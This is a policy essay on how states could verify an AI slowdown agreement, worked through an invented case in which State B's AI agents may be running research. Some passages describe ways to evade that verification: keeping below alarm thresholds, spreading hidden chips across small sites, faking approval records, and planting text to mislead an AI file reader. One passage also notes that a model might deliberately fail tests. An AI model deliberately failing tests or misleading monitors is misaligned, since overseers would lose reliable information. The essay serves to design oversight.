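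During those 24 hours, officials from the agency or a member state may watch the site and inspect any people or vehicles that leave. Chemical weapons inspectors may not search people or private cars, so MIRI's rule is much better suited to stopping someone from driving away with hard drives. But Article X does not require the accused country to preserve its electronic records.

The vote is probably the weakest part of the procedure. A would need a majority to start an inspection, whereas under the chemical weapons rules the inspection would go ahead unless three-quarters of the council voted to stop it. Article X also sets no deadline for the vote, so the 24 hours might not begin until weeks after A's request.

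Both the inspected country and the country that called for the inspection must approve the inspectors, and the agency is supposed to keep lists of acceptable people. Unless everyone agrees on the lists in advance, the inspected country could reject one name after another until the council's deadline passes. When the agency's analysts start a case, no country has called for the inspection, so it is unclear who would approve the inspectors in the requesting country's place.

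A country can receive at most 20 inspections a year, unless a majority of the council changes the number. The cap protects countries from harassment, and 20 is generous given that nobody has ever used the chemical weapons procedure. But a country that is cheating could have its allies request pointless inspections until its quota runs out, so the agreement should keep some inspections in reserve or let the council leave allies' requests out of the count.

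Members also promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other national technical means. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten such promises in the Uppsala database of arms control agreements, all in treaties between two countries, so including one in a treaty with many members would be new.

### Letting unusual compute use raise the alarm

A council vote leaves the decision with governments, which have allies to protect. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states have tended not to request challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful patron. They propose a monitoring network that would automatically trigger an inspection when it detected unusual compute use, so that no state has to accuse another. Relying on continuous monitoring has some precedent. In the database, treaty institutions use remote monitoring, such as the IAEA's cameras and seals, at eight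 to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other.

Calibrating the triggers has been left to later work and would be difficult. Suppose the agency checks 500 large sites every week, and its rule wrongly flags 1% of them. It would have to carry out five needless inspections a week, or 260 a year. Cutting this to one false alarm a month would require a rule that wrongly flags only about one check in 2,200, and a rule that strict would miss more real violations.

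A trigger based on electricity use might never go off in the hypothetical case. If B's laboratory already ran its chips at full capacity, its electricity use would not change when agents took over the choice of experiments. A trigger based on job records would be more useful, because two million research jobs in six weeks is clearly unusual for a staff of 500. But B would have to send those records to the agency routinely, and a country that planned to cheat would not volunteer them.

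After an alarm, a country could first be required to explain itself within 48 hours, as the Vienna Document requires for unusual troop movements. If the explanation did not satisfy the agency's staff, an inspection would follow unless three-quarters of the council voted to stop it. That would filter out many false alarms without giving B's allies an easy way to block inspections after real ones. B would know the rule and could try to stay just below the threshold, so the agency should also inspect some sites at random.

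### Inspectors who stay

The guest commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, August 2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", which uses permanent inspectors instead of visits. American inspectors would work inside Chinese AI companies and Chinese inspectors inside American ones. They could read, but not change, the companies' messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could also walk around the data centres and question staff.

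Much of a short-notice inspection depends on systems that companies already have. According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes and constantly log experiments and computing jobs. Giving inspectors access might then require little more than issuing them read-only accounts.

Several of the restrictions these inspectors would enforce are close to A's three statements. The inspectors would monitor how much compute goes to the laboratory's own agents, limit how long agents may work without a person, and prevent agents from starting training runs. Since they would already be in the building, they could check on any working day whether agents have permission to start training the next model, which is A's third statement.

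The proposal is less convincing on who chooses the experiments. Inspectors would select the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they are research into new capabilities. That should catch a large training run, but agents might do their research through millions of small experiments, which this method would miss. Inspectors would do better to sample jobs in proportion to the computing time they use, so that a million small jobs are together as likely to be sampled as one large job that uses the same total time.

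The amount of reading is also a serious problem. Anthropic found that human review of code became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more of it, and its reviewers know the code far better than a foreign inspector would. AI Frontiers suggests that AI agents, either the company's own or outside ones that the inspectors trust, could search the records for possible violations. In a dispute about B's agents, inspectors would need the outside ones. Agents would help but would miss things. Anthropic ran an automated Claude reviewer over its past code changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, even though those bugs were accidental and nobody had tried to hide them.

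### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators already work inside one leading laboratory, though at the company's invitation and not on behalf of a rival state. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators' job is to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess how it trains its models and how the finished models behave.

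According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and speak directly to employees. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were still no standards for evaluators' access or reporting, and no settled way to fund them.

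METR's team had started by October 15, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which adds that the company was also working with Accenture and SecureBio and was in early talks with several others. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the METR team at six people. The terms, as Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports them, are fairly generous:

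- The team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.
- Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.
- Anthropic cannot veto publication. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.
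- METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, which began in August, had weaker protection because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The newer terms would be better for a dispute like A's, because the name of the person who approved an experiment is neither customer data nor model architecture. The experiment's purpose, however, might sometimes reveal the architecture.

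In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for American legislation on frontier AI, which Amodei called an early outline. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a pledge gives an evaluator no right to stay if a company changes its mind.

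Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, supports the idea but warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it might fail because of inadequate access, too few resources or findings that carry little weight in a company's decisions. Apollo proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which the evaluators then try to verify or disprove. A's three statements would fit this format well.

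Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that "verification" is not the right word yet, because companies do not make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. This is a strong objection to an inspector certifying that B's model is safe. It is much weaker against checking A's statements about who launched the jobs, who chose the experiments and who can start a training run, because an inspector needs good records for those but no new science of AI risk.

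### Four and a half days in State B's laboratory

Suppose the restraint agreement has adopted MIRI's 24-hour deadline and the chemical weapons treaty's 84-hour limit on time inside the laboratory, and that the team has 25 members. No inspectors have ever examined an AI laboratory at short notice, so the timetable is a guess at what would be practical.

| Hours after notice | Work |
|---|---|
| 0 | B stops all automatic deletion, copies its job logs, approvals and access settings, and sends the agency a digital fingerprint of the copies |
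| 0–24 | The team travels, while officials already in the country watch the exits |
| 24–30 | Inspectors copy the current access settings and the history of changes to them |
| 24–48 | Inspectors match chips to jobs |
| 30–102 | Ten analysts trace a sample of 400 jobs back to whoever chose them |
| 36–96 | Two pairs of interviewers see 30 members of staff in private |
| 48–72 | Inspectors identify the newest model and secure a copy for testing |
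| 102–108 | The team compares its results, hears B's explanations and leaves |

**Preserving the records.** B has to copy the records itself, before any inspector arrives. The fingerprint cannot show that the copies were complete or genuine to begin with, so the inspectors should compare them with anything B sent to the agency before the dispute. If evaluators were already embedded in the laboratory, they could make the copies in the first hour.

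**Checking permissions.** A's third statement is the quickest to check, but B can make it false in seconds by withdrawing the agents' permission to start a large run. The inspectors should read the history of changes to the permissions, and an agreement should specify that the statement refers to the hour before the notice rather than the day of the inspection. The inspectors should also watch an agent try to start a harmless training job, because the computers may not enforce the written settings.

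If B's 100,000 chips sit in servers of eight, there are 12,500 servers. The inspectors could choose 300 at random and compare what each one is doing with what the job log shows. If the log were wrong for 1% of the servers, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This only tests the log for the day of the inspection. To check the previous six weeks, inspectors would add up the chip-hours in the log and compare them with the electricity records.

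The inspectors would then need to work out which jobs agents had launched. Agents may work through a person's account. If an account launches a job every few seconds all night, software is launching the jobs, but that software may not be an agent. Researchers can start a thousand runs with one short program, and this is ordinary practice, so the inspectors would have to find out who wrote the program and who decided to run it.

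To trace the decisions behind each of the 400 jobs, an analyst would look for the earliest document that proposed the experiment, see who wrote it, and check whether a person had considered any alternatives. At 20 minutes a job, with two analysts reading each one separately, the work would take about 267 hours. Ten analysts could do it in three nine-hour days. Adding records from a cooperative laboratory as blind controls would take longer or require more analysts.

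**Finding the newest model.** The agents' logs should record which model answered each request, and the laboratory's storage system should list the size and date of every saved version. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight, so saved copies are hard to overlook if they are still there. Inspectors should also ask for versions still in training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before anyone outside sees it, which is the period A is worried about.

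### Private interviews and whistleblowers

Interviews with staff are especially useful for checking A's second statement, about who chose the experiments. Baker, Kulp and colleagues considered interviews a stronger method than satellite images.

The inspectors should choose whom to interview, using the payroll and the names in the approval records, and should keep managers and officials out of the room. They should show each researcher ten experiments, five that the researcher approved and five that somebody else approved, and ask which are familiar and why they seemed worth running. General questions about how much the agents do would probably get rehearsed answers. A researcher who chose one or two experiments a day should do fairly well on this test, while one who clicked through 130 a day should do little better than chance. Honest people forget things, so the inspectors would first have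 to try the test at a cooperative laboratory to learn what a normal score is.

Interviews are much worse at finding a secret that staff are afraid to reveal. Suppose that 20 of B's 500 researchers know the agents are running the research. If inspectors interview 30 researchers at random, they have about a 72% chance of interviewing at least one of the 20. But if only two of the 20 would be willing to talk, the chance of interviewing either of them is about 12%. Both could use a safe reporting channel, if they knew about it, even if they weren't selected for an interview.

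MIRI's Article X would create a channel for whistleblowers. It protects employees, contractors, suppliers, officials and others who in good faith report concealed chips, undeclared data centres, prohibited research or false declarations. Members may not dismiss, prosecute, threaten or imprison them, and any contract that forbids them to speak is void. The protection extends to relatives and close associates. The agency must accept confidential reports and may accept anonymous ones, and members must offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and help them travel safely.

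B's promise not to punish its own citizens is worth little if B's government ordered the violation. Asylum and an anonymous channel depend less on B's good behaviour, although a whistleblower seeking asylum still has to get out of the country. A tip could be mistaken or planted by a rival, so the agency should treat it as a reason to look at a particular place, as the IAEA did with outside information in North Korea.

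The suggestions in Article IX of MIRI's draft include interviewing people who have worked on restricted research or who work on something close to it, monitoring their employment and whereabouts, and placing permanent auditors in selected organisations. If leading researchers all left their jobs and moved to the same town, the agency would have a reason to look there. The agency might have to follow quite a small number of people. A note to the draft cites David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who estimated in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to develop a frontier model with a huge amount of compute.

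Following people who have done nothing wrong is a serious intrusion, and it may become less useful. If A is right that AI agents now do the research, B needs fewer scientists, so fewer people know enough to report the work, and fewer leave old jobs where their absence would be noticed. A treaty that relied mainly on whistleblowers would therefore work least well against the most automated laboratories.

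### Is political will all that is missing?

AI Frontiers concludes that human inspectors could verify a slowdown with existing methods and that only political will is lacking. Anthropic warns that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different situations. AI Frontiers is discussing a laboratory with a known address and inspectors already inside, whereas Anthropic is worried about a developer that continues in secret while the others stop.

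Anthropic does not think verification is impossible in principle. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making it possible to verify any commitment to slow down. So both sides accept that people inside a laboratory can learn a lot about it, but they disagree on at least three other premises.

Letting inspectors in could expose a country's AI secrets. AI Frontiers argues that these secrets are already so easy to steal that mutual inspection would not change much. But Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment to keep useful information from other developers, which suggests otherwise. And if laboratories were that easy to spy on, the country requesting the inspection would have less need of it.

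Whole-lab inspection assumes that the inspectors are there before the accusation, and most of its advantages depend on this. Permanent inspectors would have their own copies of old logs and would know what a normal week looked like, while a team that arrives 24 hours after the notice would have neither. B and A could not easily set up a permanent presence in the middle of a crisis. Even at Anthropic, which wanted the evaluators and had already worked with METR for a year, about a month passed between the public commitment and METR's arrival on the new terms. If inspectors are already in place, AI Frontiers is right that the methods exist, but politicians would have to be "ready" before anybody makes a breakthrough claim.

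Money is not much of an obstacle. Thirty inspectors at each of ten laboratories would cost $300 million a year at $1 million per inspector, and Anthropic and Accenture together expect to spend at least $400 million a year to build up embedded evaluation.

The most important premise is that inspectors can find undeclared sites. AI Frontiers points out that very few companies make advanced chips. Governments could demand their production and sales records, compare the total with the chips that each country declares, and check further with satellite images and electricity data. This is a good way to find a large discrepancy. But suppose B has acquired five million chips and the audit accounts for 98% of them. The missing 2% is 100,000 chips, as many as in the laboratory that A accuses. Some would be broken or lost in resellers' paperwork, but nobody could be sure that the rest were not running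 somewhere.

Hiding them all in one place would still be hard, because the site would need over 100 megawatts of electricity and the builders, electricians and technicians would all know about it. B would have a better chance if it spread them across many sites, each too small for satellites to detect reliably. Sites of that size would be enough for agents running small experiments.

The comparison with arms control is weakest here. AI Frontiers notes that American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads by hand for more than two decades, but a hidden warhead does not help to design a better one. A few tens of thousands of hidden chips could help B to improve its models even while inspectors correctly reported no activity at the declared laboratory. AI Frontiers makes the stronger case about the laboratory that A has named, provided the inspectors are already in place. Anthropic's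 caution is justified for B's territory as a whole until somebody shows that a chip audit can be accurate to well under 1%.

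## Access without giving away secrets

If State B let inspectors examine its logs and newest model and interview its staff, State A could find out whether its accusation was true, but it might also learn how B built the model. A government that expects inspections to expose its most valuable research may refuse them even if it has broken no rule, and its accuser will probably treat the refusal as an admission of guilt.

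### When no level of access works

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control. Their clearest case is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what the inspectors saw to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003.

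Their model has two states, also called A and B. B can secretly build something forbidden, and A can watch B more or less closely. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers:

- *R* = 10 is what the agreement is worth to B, which loses it if A catches B cheating.
- *G* = 40 is what B gains if its cheating succeeds.
- *k* = 2 is the cost of trying.
- *λ* = 0.2 is the chance that an attempt succeeds before A can respond.
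- *τ* is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. More access means a higher *τ*.

B gets *R* if it complies. If it cheats, its expected payoff is *λG* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *τ*)*R* − *k*, which comes to 14 − 8*τ*. Complying is at least as good for B once *τ* reaches 50%, so A needs enough access to have at least a 50% chance of catching B.

But A must also prefer the agreement to exploiting what it has learned. Suppose the agreement is worth 12 to A, and what A learns through its access would be worth 20*τ* if A broke the agreement and raced. A then keeps the agreement as long as *τ* is no more than 60%, and any level of access between 50% and 60% suits both states. If A learned twice as much from the same access, the upper limit would fall to 30%. A would still need at least 50%, so no agreement would be possible.

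In Coe and Vaynman's model, if access revealed only whether the inspected state was cheating, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. A technology that halves what inspectors learn by accident can therefore make an agreement possible even if it doesn't help them detect more violations.

The model assumes that A never detects a violation that didn't happen, which is optimistic for AI. The historical evidence is good but easy to overstate. Coe and Vaynman's three sets of cases cover arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries, but that figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the arming this trade-off caused.

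B would not have to give A any access if A could see enough from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. AI research is much harder to observe from outside than large warships were.

### Where AI falls between silos and biotechnology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies technologies with both civilian and military uses. As Daley summarises the argument, it matters how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart and how deeply the technology is embedded in ordinary industry. A fixed missile silo is easy to recognise and stands apart from civilian life. Biotechnology is much worse in both respects. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the building around it may be full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

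Daley places AI computing uneasily between the two. A cluster of thousands of chips is a large industrial installation, but it may also run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Inspectors who checked how B used its chips could learn how fast B can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

That seems right for chips, but A's accusation is about research, which belongs at the biotechnology end of the scale or beyond it. A permitted experiment and a forbidden one could use the same chips and code, produce the same result, and differ only in whether a person chose the experiment.

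### A secret small enough to remember

In most arms control, the secrets at risk are near the thing inspectors check. Someone who counts missiles may notice how the base is defended, but cannot take a missile away. In the invented case, the secret may be the very thing A accuses B of having. If B's agents have found a better way to design AI models, the central idea might fit on one page, and an inspector who saw it could leave with it.

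Suppose a hidden device leaks 1,000 bits a second from B's laboratory. It would take about 250 years to copy a model with a trillion one-byte weights, but only 40 seconds to send a page of 5,000 characters, which an inspector with a good memory could memorize instead.

Confirming a breakthrough can therefore spread it. If A's inspectors learn the method and the agreement then collapses, A's laboratories can start from where B left off. Neutral inspectors make this less likely, but they could still take what they learned to later employers. Even a "yes" with no further detail helps a rival, because it shows that the approach works and is worth looking for. Technology can help protect other information, but it can't prevent this disclosure, since the answer is what A asked for.

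### Rerunning a sample of the work

Inspectors can check B's account of its computing by repeating some of it. For each job, B declares the program, the data and the result. Inspectors choose jobs at random, run them again and compare the results.

A small sample can be enough to detect false claims. Suppose B ran 2 million research jobs of 40 chip-hours each and lied about 5,000 of them. Rerunning 2,000 jobs chosen at random would have about a 99% chance of including at least one that B lied about. Rerunning them would take 80,000 chip-hours, or a little over three days on 1,000 chips.

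A match is strong evidence that B ran the program it declared, but it does not show who chose to run it. The rerun also exposes the code and data to whoever controls the computer. If A supplies the computer, B will worry about theft, and if B supplies it, A will worry about faked results.

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot of this method on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, which it describes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. One possible use is to show that the model a company runs for its internal AI research is the same one that passed certain tests. Amodo is also working on memory wipes, which would remove any hidden program or data from the chips. Its first test was discouraging, since wiping a rack took about 24 hours and appears to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

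### Recording the traffic

Rerunning old work is of little use if B can rewrite its records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a small device called a network tap on every data-carrying wire between a cluster and the outside world. The tap computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of everything that passes, and nobody can reconstruct the contents from the hash. A receives the hashes and B keeps the data. Months later, an auditor can demand the data behind any hash, and B cannot substitute an edited version.

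Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a larger design built around these taps. B would load a random sample of its stored data into a sealed computing room with no network connection. Computers there would rerun the work and release only an answer in a format both sides had agreed on. No confidential data would leave the building, even in encrypted form. The equipment should fit existing chips, cost less than 10% of the chips' price (ideally less than 1%) and take weeks or months to install. These are the aims of a working draft, and nobody has yet met them in a large data centre.

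The design benefits from the fact that B wants to stay in the agreement. Unlike an open attacker, which can keep trying, B fails if it is caught cheating once. But a mismatch may also come from a faulty chip, and if B can blame every mismatch on hardware, the threat of being caught deters it much less. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to measure the normal rate of faults and agree beforehand how to investigate a suspected fault.

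The hashes reveal almost nothing about the contents, although their number and timing show how busy B is. The taps also miss whatever stays inside the cluster. That gap might be informative in a dispute about agents, because a researcher who approves an experiment from a laptop sends a message across a tapped wire, while an agent running inside the cluster doesn't have to. B could fake these messages with a simple program, but it would have had to start before the accusation.

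### Testing a model in a sealed room

A sealed room can also let outsiders test B's model without copying it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a data centre that both sides have inspected and that can run computations on private material. To test A's accusation, the testers would bring sealed research tasks, B would bring the model, and only the scores would come out. Forty pass-or-fail results contain 40 bits of information, compared with about 40,000 for a page of text.

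The testers would still have to establish from the recorded traffic that this was the model running B's laboratory.

With only the scores, nobody could distinguish an incapable model from a broken test or deliberate failure. In the joint tests of 2024, the institutes resolved their disagreement over maths by reading each other's transcripts. Here, though, the transcripts would show how B's model designs research, which might be the secret itself. A reasonable compromise would be to let the testers read only the transcripts of failed attempts, since that is where they need to look for faults, and a failed attempt is less likely to contain anything worth stealing.

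A guarded room with B's own computers would be enough for a basic test. A facility that two hostile states both trust is much further off. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not reliably verify rules on data-centre computing if they adopted them today, but could after five years of serious effort.

### Proving a result without showing the data

Cryptography offers the best privacy. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a computation on secret data gave a particular result, without revealing the data. As Lawfare explains, rival parties to an AI treaty could be certain that the right code had run on the right data while seeing only the result. For example, B could prove that the chip-hours in its job records add up to a given total without revealing any individual record.

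Such a proof is only as reliable as the records. If B's software put a researcher's name on experiments that agents had chosen, even a flawless proof would count those experiments as the researcher's.

Proofs about a large model's work also take a great deal of computing. If proving one output takes a million times as much computing as producing it, proving one output in a billion, chosen at random, would add only 0.1% to the total. That share rises steeply if each proof must also cover everything the model had read beforehand. Cankaya keeps these proofs as a fallback until they mature. Adding up a job log takes far less computing than running a model, so proofs about B's totals could be practical much sooner.

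### What the test sites have shown so far

The most useful public experiment may be one designed to find out how these tools fail. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project inside a government-funded research institute. Lucid, a startup, will fit two servers, containing 16 Nvidia H100 chips in total, with equipment that should support claims about where the chips are, what jobs they run and which model they have loaded. The institute will then attack the system, for instance by faking power readings or tampering with the hardware. Lucid will not see the test plan in advance, and both have agreed to publish the results even if they are bad.

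So far there are targets but no results. One target is to estimate computing from power use to within 10%. Even if this target were met, a 10% error on B's 100,000 chips could hide 10,000 chips, enough to run about 250,000 experiments of 40 chip-hours each in six weeks.

Lucid acknowledges that its system cannot check undeclared chips and is not ready for a treaty, and that the step from two servers to 100,000 chips is unsolved. It also cites Amodo's review of the field, which found significant progress on the underlying algorithms but rated the security of the rerunning computers and the installation of taps "not on track". Nobody had begun testing a rerunning system by attacking it.

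Publishing failures is also risky. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that research on verification can show people how to cheat. Daley suggests that a trusted panel keep the most sensitive methods secret and release its conclusions with their margins of error. For now, though, untested equipment seems a bigger danger than publishing failures.

Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that, without substantial research progress, states could probably get around verification devices on or near the chips. They considered whistleblower programmes and interviews closer to ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026) reports that the devices were still not ready in December 2026. It argues that a treaty to pause training at that point would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors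 and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work.

### Equipment that both sides can trust

Neither side would trust taps built by the other's engineers, because B would suspect a hidden transmitter and A would suspect a hidden off switch. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore considers how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. The paper, which Chinese and Western researchers published together on November 24, draws on lessons from past cooperation and examines how to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims. It also presents three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, as complementary.

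In the invented case, interviews and visits would count as oversight, a cryptographic total as proof, and the taps and meters as infrastructure. Combining them makes sense because they fail in different ways. A frightened researcher may lie to an interviewer but cannot change a hash, while a tap cannot show whether a researcher read a proposal before approving it. Shih and colleagues call for more testing and for talks with governments and companies, and do not claim that the tools are ready.

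Dong (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar case for working together before trust exists. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong argues that American safety standards also protect American companies, so Beijing cannot separate the tests from those companies' interests. Dong proposes continuous, independent checks that both sides design, supported by cryptographic evidence that hides a model's weights and data. Dong's article and the joint paper are encouraging signs that researchers in both countries want this work, though neither commits a government to anything.

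Daley sets a stricter condition, called filterability. The verification system must separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state must be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. A promise from inspectors to ignore what they didn't come to see is not enough. Without filterability, the inspected state may withhold data because it fears spying. The other state then becomes less certain and asks for more access, which gives the inspected state even more to fear.

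Better analysis can make the spiral worse, because software that spots a forbidden training run can also be used to extract information from harmless-looking data. A year of hourly totals might reveal how often B starts a new project. B also has to consider what A's future AI systems could extract from data that A stores today. A sensible rule would release one answer for the whole disputed period and limit how often A can ask. Daley doubts that any system can filter perfectly against a hostile state, and calls the idea conjecture for frontier AI.

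### Do rivals already have the secrets?

This effort would be unnecessary if B had few secrets left to protect. AI Frontiers argues that states can already steal most of what AI companies know. Staff move between companies, publish papers and describe breakthroughs on internal chat systems. Foreign governments can bribe or threaten insiders, break into networks and plant spyware in hardware.

The argument is plausible for general know-how that thousands of people have used for a year, but much less convincing for a method that is six weeks old. If A is right, AI agents did the research, so there may be only a handful of people for a spy to bribe.

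An inspection could also harm B by revealing the method sooner than A would have stolen it. Suppose A has an 80% chance of stealing the method within a year. If an inspection revealed it now, B would lose its 20% chance of keeping the method secret that year, and up to a year's lead. In a dispute where A thinks weeks could be decisive, most of the method's value may be in that lead.

The argument from theft is therefore a fair reason to accept imperfect secrecy, but a poor reason for B to let A's experts read everything.

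### What B could prove without exposing its method

| Statement | What inspectors need to know | Must anyone read the experiments? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' research jobs used at least 80,000 chips on average | The size and time of each job, and who or what launched it | No |
| No person chose the experiments for more than half of that computing time | Who proposed each experiment, and whether a person considered alternatives | Often |
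| Agents have permission to settle the design of the next model and start training it | The access settings, their history and the result of a harmless test | No |

Permissions are the easiest to check without revealing secrets, because a list of who can start a training run doesn't have to describe the model. For the chips, B could release a single total from hashed records, with reruns and power readings to check that the jobs were real. Inspectors would still have to establish whether each account that launched a job belonged to an agent or a person, but they could do that without learning what the experiment was for.

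Checking who chose the experiments is much harder, because the document that proposes an experiment may contain the idea B wants to keep secret. B could hide the contents of the proposals and still share records of when they were reviewed, which would answer part of the question. If one researcher approved 100 experiments in five minutes, the approval meant little. If a researcher spent an hour on each of two proposals a day, B's story becomes more believable.

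Somebody has to read the proposals in the unclear cases, and an AI model might be a better choice than a person. The model could read the 400 sampled files in a sealed room and release three percentages: chosen by a person, not chosen by a person, and unclear. The two sides could then erase the model so that it kept no memory of B's method. However, B might plant text in the files to mislead the model, and either side might suspect the other of having trained it to favour one answer. Both would therefore first have to test it on blind controls from a cooperative laboratory. If it did badly, B would have to accept human readers who might remember its method, or A would have to accept not knowing who chose the experiments.

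## What a finding can settle, and whether it comes in time

Even if State B can open its laboratory to inspectors without revealing its secrets, State A may start racing before they report. If the report arrives in time, State A still has to decide how much to believe it.

### How fast is fast enough

The IAEA has already had to decide what "in time" means for nuclear material. It estimates the conversion time, which is how long a country would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming the factories exist, the methods work and the rest of the bomb is ready. Timeliness goals then set how soon inspectors should notice that enough material for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, is missing. The goals below come from the IAEA's 2001 glossary and apply where the agency has not ruled out undeclared material.

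| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The top row allows more time than the reasoning behind it supports. A country that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish the parts about three weeks before the agency was due to notice. NPPP (2014), a research project at the University of Texas, had considerable doubt that the agency could detect a diversion in time, even at the few plants where timely detection matters most. According to FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, the agency has in practice given its quantity goals more weight than its speed goals.

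For AI, the conversion time would run from the first forbidden act to the point where A can no longer respond. Daley argues that detecting a forbidden training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. Inspectors can lock up plutonium again, but they can never be sure they have found every copy of a model.

An agreement could copy the IAEA's method but not its numbers. If B's agents only write code, a yearly visit might be enough. If they choose the experiments but people approve each training run, inspectors might need to check every month. If agents can start a training run themselves, only the run remains, and the check has to finish well before it does. Meta's Llama 3 trained for at least 54 days. These inspection intervals are guesses, and they would shrink as methods improved. Daley also points out that a reasoning model can gain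 new abilities from extra computing while in use, without a new training run.

### How long each check takes

A chemical weapons inspection can take longer than the eight and a half days worked out earlier. Twelve hours is the shortest notice allowed, the accused state can agree to a longer inspection, and the team needs time to travel. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the preliminary report can take up to 72 hours after the team gets home, so A might wait 12 days or more for anything in writing.

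For most declared sites, the tighter limits on travel and briefing cut the total to 123 hours, or about five days. Any sensible agreement would make B's largest laboratory a declared site, so the shorter timetable is the one to copy.

The last column of this table shows how much an ability would grow during each check if it doubled every three months, as the leading models' efficiency at choosing experiments has on TasteVal.

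| Check | Time | Growth meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanation, as under the Vienna Document | 2 days | 2% |
| AI laboratory inspection with a 24-hour deadline, not counting the vote | 4.5 days | 3% |
| Chemical weapons inspection, most declared sites | 5 days | 4% |
| Open Skies flight | up to 7 days | 5% |
| Chemical weapons inspection, any other site | 8.5 days | 7% |
| Joint test of B's model, as planned earlier | 10 days | 8% |
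| IAEA request to North Korea, up to the finding of a breach | 51 days | 47% |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | 77 days | 80% |
| CIA announcement on the Kara Sea tremor | 80 days | 84% |

At this pace, A loses little by waiting one week but a great deal by waiting eleven weeks. A fears compounding acceleration more than a steady doubling. Cotra's naive extrapolation of such acceleration reaches superintelligence within a year, while Davidson thinks a shortage of chips or ideas might prevent a runaway.

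The invented series from earlier, in which each improvement takes 20% less time than the one before, gives a rough idea of when a check becomes too slow. The first improvement takes six months and the whole series takes 30. An inspection of eight and a half days is shorter than the improvement under way for almost 29 months, but an eleven-week assessment is shorter only for about the first 18. If the whole series took a single year, the inspection would still be fast enough for more than ten months, but the assessment would be too slow from the start.

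So a one-week check is probably fast enough except near the end of a runaway. A larger delay comes before the inspection, because A accused B only after agents had been running the research for six weeks. Even with a prompt inspection, the total delay is about 50 days. Halving the inspection time would save four days, while routine records that prompted an alarm in the second week would save about four weeks.

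### A standstill while inspectors work

Chemical weapons inspectors watch a site's exits but may not unreasonably delay its normal work, so an inspection does not stop the suspected activity. An AI agreement could require a temporary standstill. Once the notice arrived, B's agents would launch no new research jobs, and nobody would start or continue a large training run. B could save its progress on a run and resume it later, and it could keep serving customers throughout.

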